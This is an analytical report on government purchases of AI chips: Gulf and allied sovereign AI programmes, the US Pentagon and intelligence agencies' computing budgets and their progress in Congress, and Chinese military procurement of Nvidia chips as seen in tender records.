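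State ownership also doesn't give the government full control over these chips. Humain agreed in 2025 to build a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI, Musk's AI company. At 2.7 kilowatts per chip, that site could hold about 190,000 chips. They would be in Saudi Arabia and might belong to a state-owned company, but an American customer would use them. G42 has similar ambitions, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export.

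Qatar appears to be following the UAE's model. According to *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a blog post by the software company iFynx, Qatar may import up to 300,000 AI chips through 2028. Qai, a company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, would get 100,000, and data centres run by American companies would get the rest. The figures are provisional because the US government has not published all the terms.

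### What the Iran war changed in the Gulf

Iran's wartime strikes on Amazon's data centres exposed a weakness in these plans by proving that Iran could hit large computing sites in the Gulf. A campus with tens of thousands of chips in two buildings is an easier target than the South Korean chips, which are spread across several companies' data centres.

Investors have not obviously pulled back. Ruth Berry of Nvidia said in October that the company's plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Nvidia has chips to sell there, so its reassurance is weak evidence by itself. Khazna's finished buildings are better evidence. Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*).

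However, developers often finish what they have already paid for, even when the risk has risen. Khazna is mobilising for the next phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, and new money from outside investors would be a better sign of confidence. The opening may slip into 2027, but large data centres often run late, so a delay of a few months wouldn't prove that the war was responsible.

The war made it more dangerous for the UAE to host computing power, but easier to buy it. The UAE earned its access to chips, through a commercial import deal, by helping in the war. An observer can't tell from this whether any of the chips will be used for military purposes.

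### Japan, the European Union, Britain and India

Japan mostly subsidises private cloud companies. In 2024, for example, the economy ministry agreed to pay up to half the cost of Sakura Internet's plan to install about 10,000 GPUs by March 2028. The state also has its own machine for researchers and companies, ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 H200 GPUs.

The European Union wants to use public and private money to build up to five gigafactories, which would hold about 500,000 chips in all. The EU's largest existing public supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

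Britain promised in 2025 to expand its public AI computing 20-fold by 2030. Most of the capacity it had then was in Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, so keeping the promise would take roughly 100,000 chips of the same kind, or a smaller number of newer chips.

India's government subsidises the rental of GPUs from private companies. Startups and researchers rent them through a public scheme at a reduced price of less than a dollar an hour. The government first aimed for 10,000 GPUs and reported about 38,000 by late 2025. That figure counts the GPUs companies have agreed to offer, so it doesn't show how many were installed or in use.

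| Buyer | Announced | Installed |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea (government share) | 50,000 | At least 10,584 |
| UAE | Up to 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42 | About 7,000 H100-equivalents at Microsoft in late 2025; new buildings for about 75,000 chips not yet running |
| Saudi Arabia (Humain) | Up to 600,000 in three years, some in the US | Unclear; 35,000 approved in 2025 |
| Japan | About 10,000 at Sakura Internet by March 2028 | 6,128 in a separate state machine |
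| European Union | Up to 500,000 in gigafactories | None in gigafactories; about 24,000 in JUPITER |
| Britain | Roughly 100,000 by 2030 | 5,448 in Isambard-AI in 2025 |
| India | About 38,000 | Unclear |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because they mix chip generations and some include chips that private companies will own. But no buyer in the table has a confirmed stock close to its announced total. Most of the plans run for several years, which explains part of the gap. The European gigafactories differ in that construction hasn't started.

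### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

The widest comparison of national programmes is CNAS's Sovereign AI Index. Its August 2026 update lists 185 projects. Infrastructure accounts for 59% of them, or about 109, AI models for 32% and data for 9%, with some projects in more than one category. Nvidia has a 45% share of the infrastructure projects, or about 49. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

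Disclosed investment is concentrated in a few countries. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of it, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90%. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

CNAS warns that these totals combine money at different stages, including announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and payments already made for working machines. The stage isn't consistently clear from the documents behind the index. The index therefore ranks disclosed commitments, so a state that announces ten years of spending at once will look larger than one that approves money each year, as South Korea does, even if both end up with the same number of chips.

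A project's budget can be much larger than the cost of its hardware. CNAS lists Abu Dhabi's Oracle cloud at $3.54 billion, or nearly $900,000 for each of its roughly 4,000 GPUs, compared with about $102,000 per GPU in South Korea's 2025 purchase. The $3.54 billion matches the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi announced for its whole digital government strategy for 2025–2027, so most of it probably pays for things other than hardware.

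Counting projects has a similar problem. A rise in the number of projects shows that more governments are interested, but not how much computing they have. A French addition to a national supercomputer, with 112 AMD chips already running, counts as one project, and so does a planned Spanish health centre with a budget of $97 million and no chips specified yet.

### Which programmes have a declared military user?

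The seven programmes in the table are for companies, researchers and public services. None of their main public descriptions lists the armed forces as an intended user. The Sovereign AI Index doesn't count military users.

At least two of the governments behind these programmes are separately building computing capacity for military AI. France, an EU member, has Asgard. South Korea's defence ministry is planning its own data centre, as 강 (2026) reported in *육·해·공에 흩어진 GPU 통합…국방AI데이터센터 밑그림 착수*. The army, navy, air force and defence agencies now run their own AI machines on separate networks for administration, battlefield operations and weapons research. The ministry wants to combine their GPUs into one pool and assign computing power to each network as needed, if security rules allow. A secure zone would let developers work with secret data, and the centre could later support a new command-and-control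 system.

The civilian programmes may still do some defence work. Telecompaper reports that some of South Korea's 215 projects involve 25 government ministries. South Korea has fewer than 25 full ministries, so the count must include smaller agencies, and it may well include the defence ministry. Civilian and defence work are even harder to separate in the UAE, because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser.

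South Korea's defence ministry has not yet said how many chips it wants. It expects to finish its plan, including a proposed site, total cost and yearly budget, in the second half of 2027. Outsiders should learn more about the country's military computing from those details and the tender that follows than they did from the announcement of 260,000 GPUs.

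## What is the United States buying for its armed forces and spy agencies?

In 2026 the Trump administration sought about $55 billion for AI computing, $46 billion of it for the Pentagon and $9 billion for the spy agencies. Congress had not funded the Pentagon's part by late November. The spy agencies' request is secret, so outsiders can't easily track it. The administration made the most progress with $800 million that it moved from other accounts.

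### The Pentagon's $46 billion request

The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), published in April, requests $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure":

$29.5 billion (AI Arsenal) + $4.2 billion (DISA equipment) + $12.3 billion (DISA operations) = $46.0 billion.

The $46 billion total includes both the $29.5 billion and a separate $4.2 billion for the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's shared computing. The department uses the same name for the $46 billion total and the $4.2 billion line, so they are easy to confuse. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* notes that the $4.2 billion line had no funding in 2025 or 2026 and that the Pentagon had not named an agency to run it, but the overview assigns it to DISA.

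With the AI Arsenal money, the Pentagon would build data centres at several sites and install a first fleet of GPUs and AI supercomputers, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026). The buildings would be hardened against attack and approved as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), where staff may handle the most secret intelligence. The department does not say how many chips it would buy. It wants to stop paying for "scattered clusters" of GPUs and manage its GPUs as one supply. A Pentagon official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* said the Arsenal would "maximize federal buying power", build strategic advantage, and support AI across the federal government.

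According to the overview, regional centres in the United States and abroad would support a "strategic training core" and operations alongside the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces. Units in the field would get small data centres in containers. Some of the money for this "sovereign" infrastructure would pay for machines that contractors, rather than the state, own and run.

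Much of DISA's operations money wouldn't buy chips either. Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, lists overdue maintenance and upgrades to secure rooms among the money's uses. Converting the whole $46 billion into GPUs would therefore greatly overestimate how many the government would buy.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment, but the Pentagon has not shown how it would replace the chips. The Arsenal falls under a budget line for the Secretary's office, and planned regular spending on all programmes in that line ranges from $135 million to $438 million a year from 2028 to 2031. Leading chips have typically been used for frontier training for about four years, so the Pentagon would need another very large sum in the early 2030s to keep its fleet up to date.

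### From a budget request to a working chip

A president's budget request has no legal force. Congress acts on it through two kinds of law. An authorisation, such as the annual defence bill, approves programmes and sets limits but doesn't normally supply money. An appropriation lets a department sign contracts up to a stated sum.

The department then picks a supplier and signs a contract. Builders put up or refit a data centre, and the supplier installs the chips. Before anyone can load secret data, security officials must accredit the site. They inspect its walls, entrances, shielding against electronic eavesdropping and links to other networks. A government can therefore own working chips that are not yet approved for the job it bought them for.

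The Pentagon hoped to fund the Arsenal through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate by simple majority instead of the 60 of 100 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. A reconciliation bill can also provide money directly, without a separate appropriation. The administration put $350 billion of its roughly $1.5 trillion defence request into such a bill, including all $46 billion for AI infrastructure.

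Relying on reconciliation money was risky, but there was a precedent. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that the administration had also assumed such money in the previous year's defence request. Congress passed that bill. The choice did not mean that AI was a low priority, because the same package contained munitions, drones and fighter aircraft.

### How the money stalled in Congress

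By June 2026, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, the Republicans who chair the Senate Appropriations Committee and its defence subcommittee, did not expect the package to pass, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*.

The regular bills moved ahead separately. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) set aside $1.072 trillion in discretionary money, which Congress approves each year. The Senate Armed Services Committee backed an annual defence bill that authorises the president's discretionary request. But the Pentagon had requested no discretionary money for the Arsenal, so Congress could approve that request in full without funding the Arsenal. In early December Congress was still working on the annual defence bill.

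In July, House Republicans proposed $60 billion for defence through reconciliation instead of $350 billion. The budget resolution needed to start the process passed the House by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on one before the November midterm elections, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026). Democrats won the midterms and take control of Congress in January.

Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, renewed their appeals for the $350 billion defence package in mid-November. By then, some Pentagon officials were reportedly working with congressional committees on a smaller budget (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). House Republicans said the package could not pass without spending cuts elsewhere (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, still called reconciliation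 an option.

Senate appropriators offered a partial rescue on 19 November, moving nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into their regular spending bill. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), a summary of reporting by Breaking Defense, names their priorities as drones, munitions and the Golden Dome missile defence system. The Pentagon had requested much more than that for these three alone:

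$53.6 billion (drones) + $47.0 billion (munitions) + $17.5 billion (Golden Dome) = $118.1 billion.

That leaves no obvious room for AI data centres, though the appropriators could still have included a small sum for them.

The Pentagon could also ask for less at first. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the drone money was meant to last five years, so the Pentagon could accept $10 billion now and seek the rest later. If it spread the AI money over five years too, the first year would cost about $9 billion. But Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office is responsible for the Arsenal, named low-cost autonomous weapons when discussing what to protect if reconciliation failed.

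The emergency request that the White House sent Congress in June, mainly to pay for the Iran war, has no dedicated money for the AI software that Trump's directives require, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). Lackey calls for more spending on such software but works for a company that sells it. Still, commands mostly buy software from the same operating accounts that fund training and maintenance, and the war has drained those accounts. Even if the chips arrived, some commands might struggle to pay for programs to run on them.

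The Republicans who opposed the package mostly objected to its effect on the national debt, not to AI, so its failure would be weak evidence of how much American leaders want military computing power.

| Item | Amount | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | $29.5 billion | Requested; reconciliation stalled in November |
| DISA equipment for AI | $4.2 billion | Requested; reconciliation stalled in November |
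| DISA operations for AI | $12.3 billion | Requested; reconciliation stalled in November |
| Chips for spy agencies | $9 billion | White House approval in May; needs Congress |
| Faster purchases of computing capacity | $800 million | Administration moving existing funds in May |

A smaller project has got further than any of these. DISA has awarded Hewlett Packard Enterprise a $931 million agreement to modernise the agency's data centres and provide cloud computing. The agreement is for general computing, and DISA hasn't said how much of the money will go on AI chips.

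### Why the spy agencies ran short

The spy agencies are short of advanced AI chips, and part of their problem is buildings. Current and former officials told The New York Times that the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies on classified networks did not have enough of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT, which required them. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the May 2026 report as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*.

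A typical Grace Blackwell system has 72 GPUs in one rack, linked closely enough to share the work of running a very large model. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, too much for ordinary air cooling. A data centre needs pipes to bring liquid to the chips and a much larger power supply, so an agency with an older building can't simply replace its servers with these racks.

The agencies also can't borrow capacity from an ordinary commercial data centre, because their classified networks never connect to the public internet and run on separate machines under stricter security rules. They mainly use classified clouds that Amazon runs, so they had to wait for Amazon and other providers to build suitable sites. Working on unclassified networks would be quicker but could expose secrets.

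Money was short too. The officials said the agencies had not set aside enough in earlier years, before it was clear how much computing new models would need. By 2026, commercial customers were also competing for the same chips.

Even with the right chips, an agency needs permission to use the model. OpenAI's Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA, so the agency needed a separate deal. Anthropic's Mythos could run on older chips, and the White House let the NSA keep using it even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain threat. That exception suggests the chip shortage was serious enough that officials would overlook a dispute with a supplier to work around it.

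### How many chips would $9 billion buy?

The answer depends on the all-in cost per chip, including its share of the servers, network and building:

number of GPUs = budget ÷ all-in cost per GPU.

South Korea paid about $155,000 per GPU in 2026, and cloud companies put those chips in their own data centres. A classified American site would also need a secure, liquid-cooled building, so $200,000 per GPU is a reasonable guess. This estimate is meant to cover infrastructure because some of the $9 billion is for that. The table counts each Grace Blackwell GPU as 2.5 H100-equivalents and compares the result with Colossus 2, xAI's site in Tennessee, which has about 1.16 million H100-equivalents.

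| Assumed cost per GPU | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 90,000 | 225,000 | 19% |
| $200,000 | 45,000 | 112,500 | 10% |
| $300,000 | 30,000 | 75,000 | 6% |

All the spy agencies together would thus get perhaps a tenth of the computing power one company has at one site. Planned commercial projects are larger still. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion to help OpenAI lease a data centre campus in Ohio. That is about 28 times the spy agencies' request, though a guarantee is a promise to cover another company's obligations if it can't pay, not money spent on chips.

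But the agencies don't need to match a company that serves millions of customers. Forty-five thousand GPUs would be plenty for running models, since a few hundred chips could probably have handled Maven's language-model work on its busiest day in the Iran war. At the same $200,000 per GPU, even the $800 million from other accounts would buy 4,000, more than Venado's 2,560. Those 4,000 could relieve the worst of the shortage if the agencies had somewhere to put them. Forty-five thousand GPUs would need about 120 megawatts, at the 2.7 kilowatts per chip that South Korea's national centre allows.

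The AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion would buy about 150,000 GPUs at the same cost per GPU, or 370,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than the 300,000 needed to train a model like GPT-6 Astra in 90 days, although the Pentagon plans to divide its chips among several sites. By the time it had built and accredited those sites, the fleet would probably be too small to train a frontier model. If training runs kept growing 4.3-fold a year, a leading run two years later would need about 5.5 million H100s for the same 90 days, 15 times what the Arsenal would have.

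### Company chips on government land

The government may get more computing power from companies than from its own purchases. Amazon plans to spend $50 billion upgrading its government cloud services, more than five times the spy agencies' request. Amazon would own the machines, so they would not appear in a count of government-owned computers.

Wilkins (2026) reports in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* that in November 2026 the Army offered land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, to developers of commercial data centres. Developers would lease the land long term, and the Army will consider only proposals that include a power plant. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to draw up a plan for private data centres on its bases. Picon (2026) reports in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that House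 appropriators have added a requirement to scrutinise such proposals.

An analyst looking at satellite images of Fort Hood could easily mistake a commercial data centre for a military one, because it is inside the base's fence. The Army might reserve part of the centre for its own work, but only the lease or a separate contract would show that.

Washington can also influence who gets computing power without buying any. The government controls the power supply at the Ohio site, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was helping to decide which AI company would get it. This gives the government some leverage over the company, but not a right to use its chips.

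### The Energy Department's machines

The Energy Department runs both civilian science laboratories and the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, but its largest announced AI machines are for science. In October 2025 the department announced two Nvidia systems for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Solstice would have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs and Equinox 10,000. Together they would have about 275,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the central estimate of what the spy agencies' $9 billion could buy. Private companies are helping to pay for Solstice.

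The department also announced two AMD systems, Lux and Discovery, for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Discovery needs high-precision arithmetic because it is designed for conventional scientific simulation as well as AI. Weapons designers also use high-precision arithmetic, but its presence in Discovery is not a sign of weapons work.

Los Alamos is getting two machines. Mission, due in 2027, will do classified work for the nuclear weapons programme, while Vision will do open science. Both use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which South Korea's science ministry also ordered in 2026 for companies and researchers. Knowing the chip model therefore doesn't help an observer tell weapons work from civilian research here, but knowing a machine's network and users does. Both can change later, as they did with Venado.

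### Military advantage or catching up?

The spy agencies' $9 billion request looks mainly like an attempt to catch up. The agencies could not run models that ordinary businesses were already using, and they wanted the same chips those businesses had. The amount is large for a government but small compared with the cost of a leading company's fleet of chips. Officials told reporters about a specific shortage, and the White House refused to discuss it and criticised the leak. The request was kept secret, which a government trying to impress a rival would have had little reason to do.

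The Pentagon's plans go further. They include a training core, overseas computing centres and containers for units in the field, which it would have little need for if it only wanted to replace its old clusters. It has also requested $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", but the details are classified. These plans suggest that the Pentagon wants to use AI in warfare on a larger scale, and its officials say they want a strategic advantage.

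Yet much of the request is meant to fix an inefficient system. The department calls its current way of buying GPUs "fiscally unsustainable", and DISA's share includes repairs it has put off. Another $500 million would support AI projects in cyber operations and intelligence, but also in manufacturing and maintenance. The Pentagon says the Arsenal would also support the rest of the federal government, so its size alone does not show what it is for.

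Catching up with American companies could also put the armed forces ahead of a foreign military. A CIA analyst who gets a model that a bank has used for months may still have a better one than a foreign counterpart has. Both explanations could therefore be true, and a rival might reasonably worry about the purchase even if the agencies only wanted to catch up.

The contracts would reveal more than the budget request. One large, tightly linked cluster would suggest that the Pentagon plans to train its own models, whereas many smaller sites would be better suited to running models for commands and offices. Outsiders may find such details harder to get. The Pentagon's AI office, which oversees Maven and is now called the Super Intelligence Office, has removed most of its leadership and organisational details from its website (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger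 after Trump-ordered rebrand*). In November 2026, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.

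## What do the Chinese military's purchases show?

China publishes nothing as detailed as the Pentagon's budget request, so outsiders study the notices in which Chinese military units invite bids and announce winners. These show that many parts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, want American AI chips, and often what they want them for. Outsiders can't work out how many of these chips the PLA has, because the notices record requests and awards rather than deliveries, and the quantities they mention are tiny compared with China's total supply.

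### WireScreen's 540 records

The broadest study of chips in these notices is *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. John Costello, a former White House cyber official who works there, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. By his count, more than 540 name a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177, more than any other model, followed by the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

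Not all of the 540 records show breaches of American export controls. The United States did not restrict sales of the A100 to China until October 2022, nearly four years into the period. Nvidia designed the A800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and WireScreen's 70 records of that chip date from the year or so when Nvidia could legally sell it in China. Even then, buyers on the Entity List, the US government's export blacklist, needed a licence.

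WireScreen's headline uses the word "acquiring", but the 540 records show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips, not that the chips arrived, as The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) points out. The Wire China's *How the PLA has tried to get around chip export controls* calls them requests. Costello nevertheless told the Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military.

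Some of the chips very probably arrived. Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before naming it the winner, and military units would be unlikely to keep advertising for Nvidia chips for years if nobody could supply them. But some tenders failed, and the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which builds supercomputers for the military, had to repost some of its requests in another form after the export controls of 2022 and 2023. A count of tender records may therefore include the same unmet need twice.

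The largest contract in the study was worth 396 million yuan, or about $55 million. The National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List since 2015, awarded it for a cluster of 474 nodes, the separate computers that make up a larger machine. WireScreen's announcement doesn't name the chips, but the price limits what they could be:

$55 million ÷ 474 nodes ≈ $116,000 per node.

Eight H100s, the number in a standard server, would have cost $272,000 at the 2022 price of $34,000 each, so the nodes probably held fewer or cheaper chips. Even if the university had spent the whole $55 million on H100s, with nothing left for servers or networking, it could have bought only about 1,600.

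### CSET's requests and the sixteen H100s

Probasco and colleagues at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, studied the purpose of the requests more than their number. Their February 2026 report drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick these out of a larger collection, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves.

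Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many were for trials or prototypes. They could not tell whether the PLA went on to use anything the projects produced. Other researchers would have trouble checking the work, because the original notices are no longer online and CSET does not publish references to them, citing their sensitivity.

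In April 2026, two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, published *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which describes hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which could help predict how an object looks to radar or a heat sensor. The laboratory planned to use two Chinese language models in the work. The larger model fits on two H100s, so sixteen would leave plenty of capacity for adapting the models or running several copies.

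Another request, from July 2025, was for a server with Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick suggest this could be useful for modelling weapons, among many other tasks.

The number of requests can exceed the number of purchases. CSET's February collection includes notices of intent, which a unit publishes before it invites bids, as well as requests for price quotations and open tenders. A unit could publish all three for one planned purchase. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from these documents.

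### Universities and their 56 chips

C4ADS, a nonprofit research group in Washington, examined procurement contracts from Chinese universities and research institutes rather than the armed forces. According to its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, these institutions procured at least 56 restricted American-designed chips between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. The chips were worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each.

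Here too, "procured" covers more than one stage of buying. One of C4ADS's examples is a tender from Shanghai Maritime University, which wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. C4ADS lists the tender as having no winner yet. If its total of 56 chips includes those twelve, more than a fifth had no supplier at the time.

The military connection is also looser than in WireScreen's data. C4ADS (2026) reports that most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Shanghai Maritime University, for instance, has supplied a state shipbuilder's design institute. Such a tie makes military use possible, but a port's remote-control system is a plausible civilian use.

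A buyer's closer ties to the armed forces don't always show what its chips are for. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xian does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for its management school for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to a review of 26 procurement and corporate records in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026).

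Sometimes even the number and type of chips are unclear. In June 2026 the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, also on the Entity List, awarded a contract for Nvidia graphics cards and small desktop AI computers. The notice gave the quantity as "one batch", according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). The notice also didn't specify whether the cards were the standard version, which needs an American licence, or the version Nvidia makes for China. The batch cost $22,000, so it can't have been large. The contract is evidence of a gap in enforcement, but it adds almost nothing to an estimate of China's military computing power.

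### How much is that next to China's whole supply?

Epoch AI estimates that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 and that China had about 10% of them, or roughly 1.5 million. The table compares some of the documented requests and awards with China's total. It counts an A100 as a third of an H100 and every chip reported by C4ADS as a full H100, which overstates the computing power of some of them.

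| Request or award | Latest stage on record | H100-equivalents | Share of China's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four servers for a cyber unit, if each held eight A100s | Request | About 11 | 0.0007% |
| Sixteen H100s for a PLA laboratory | Request | 16 | 0.001% |
| C4ADS's 56 chips | Award, with at least one open tender among the examples | Up to 56 | 0.004% |
| The defence university's 474-node cluster | Award | Up to about 1,600 | 0.1% |
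| All 540 WireScreen records, if each were for sixteen H100s | Requests and awards | 8,640 | 0.6% |

The last row is only an illustration, because order sizes vary. But the Times reported that the numbers of chips in WireScreen's analysis were well below 100,000. Even 100,000 H100s would be less than 7% of China's supply.

The military's documented purchases are similarly small in value compared with Nvidia's licensed sales in China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its licensed Hopper chips there in the third quarter of 2026, before it stopped shipping them, according to *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). That is about 44 times the value of the defence university's contract, the largest WireScreen documented in seven years of records.

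A small share of the national supply can still matter to an armed force, because most military uses of AI need few chips. In January 2024, the cyber unit in the table posted a request for four servers that had to support hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Four servers could be useful for that, even though they would not noticeably change a count of China's chips.

The stated task, such as cracking passwords or controlling a group of drones, therefore reveals more about a unit's plans than the number of chips does. The PLA includes such detail partly because it wants bids from commercial companies that have not worked with it before, and they need to know what to build.

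### What the records leave out

CSET's collection contains no classified documents, and secret projects might well be the largest. The published notices do cover some very sensitive work, though nobody outside knows what fraction of it. For example, the Times reported that units working on simulations of nuclear explosions were among those that openly sought Nvidia chips.

Outsiders can also learn little about Chinese-made chips from the studies. WireScreen and C4ADS looked for American technology, so their totals leave out any Huawei chips the PLA bought. The PLA certainly buys some Chinese-made chips. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, found that the military had awarded contracts to companies whose products run on Huawei's AI chips, the Times reported. Many of the notices that McFaul and Bresnick read also require domestic technology. To estimate the PLA's computing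 power, an analyst would need to count these chips first, because they may well provide most of it.

Any count of chips the military owns leaves out rented computing. In January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each for access to servers with eight H200s. One contract cost 441,700 yuan (about $62,000), roughly what the management school paid to buy a single H200.

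That contract also gives a rough price for converting larger rental deals into chips. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force, which handles supplies and transport, awarded a framework agreement for GPU time worth 20 million yuan, or $2.8 million. If one server is what the school's 441,700 yuan paid for, then

441,700 yuan ÷ (8 chips × 7 months) ≈ 7,900 yuan per chip per month

20 million yuan ÷ (7,900 yuan × 12 months) ≈ 210 chips for a year.

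The logistics force may have agreed to a different price for different chips, and a framework agreement normally sets terms for future orders without committing the buyer to spend the full amount. Still, a couple of hundred chips available for a year would be several times everything C4ADS counted, and the military would own none of them.

Other rental requests can't be converted at all. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required that the supplier be able to provide Nvidia GPUs. A core is one of the many processors inside an ordinary computer chip, so the figure doesn't show how much GPU time the PLA unit expected to use.

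Most of these gaps would make the true total larger than the recorded one, though failed tenders and repeated notices would make it smaller. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate how many restricted chips reach China, because it covered about half a year and counted only chips that a document named. The PLA's real holdings could be many times what the records show, mainly because of classified purchases and Chinese-made chips, but the records give no way to estimate the multiple.

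### Does the Chinese military rely on American chips?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China's military doesn't need American chips and "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. He was still defending chip sales to China in December 2026. An Nvidia spokesman, John Rizzo, told the Times that China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare".

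McFaul and Bresnick point to requests in which PLA units have kept asking for Nvidia chips by name, including export-controlled ones, and have described military work they want to do with them. The Pentagon also noted in its December 2025 report on China's armed forces that they still relied on American AI chips, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tougher policies towards China. In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that China was trying to evade export controls to get the most advanced chips for its military.

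The requests show that the PLA has some use for American chips, but not that it depends on them. A military that expected Washington to cut off repairs and software updates in a war might keep Nvidia chips out of its most important systems and still buy some for research, where losing them would do less harm. The small budgets and short deadlines in CSET's collection fit that explanation.

WireScreen's evidence fits less well with the view that these purchases are for basic research. The company stresses that operational units are among the buyers, and a cyber unit that cracks passwords is probably not doing basic research. But the largest contract WireScreen found came from a university. The military is probably buying chips for both research and operations.

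Rizzo also said that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, and that the PLA's requests fell far short of that. This is a good reason to doubt that the PLA was using these purchases to train a frontier model, but not to dismiss them, since a unit that only wants to run a model needs far fewer chips.

The claim about "millions to spare" is doubtful too. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make millions of chips in 2026, but Chinese companies also want those chips, and these companies still spent $2.4 billion on Nvidia's in a single quarter. Rizzo could still be right that China has enough for its military. Huawei's three buildings at Horinger alone hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents, more than nine times the 8,640 in the table's illustration.

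If Chinese chips are plentiful enough, the PLA must have some other reason to keep asking for Nvidia's, and software is a likely one. The commission found that China trails in chip performance, memory, and alternatives to CUDA, the software that developers use to program Nvidia's chips. A laboratory whose programs already run on CUDA would have to adapt them to Huawei hardware and test them again. For a project with a six-month deadline, buying a few Nvidia chips may be quicker.

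Both sides have a stake in the answer. Nvidia wants to sell in China, while McFaul and Bresnick support tighter controls and published their article two days before a House committee was due to discuss them. Neither side has published the most useful comparison, which would show how many chips from each country the PLA received and which systems it put them in.

### Military-civil fusion

McFaul and Bresnick also reply to Huang that even if the PLA bought no chips, it would still be using Chinese civilian models, many of which companies trained on American-designed hardware. In August 2025, for example, a unit asked for a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Earlier, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a training ground for cyber operations that worked with DeepSeek and other models and could carry out "intelligent attack".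 Other requests involved propaganda and controlling groups of unmanned vehicles.

This is an example of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of using civilian companies, universities and research for military purposes. Probasco and colleagues explain that China's big state defence companies have struggled to develop the technology the PLA wants for AI-enabled warfare, so the PLA increasingly looks to commercial firms. Its notices mention DJI drones, Unitree robotic dogs and algorithms from iFlytek, a speech-recognition company.

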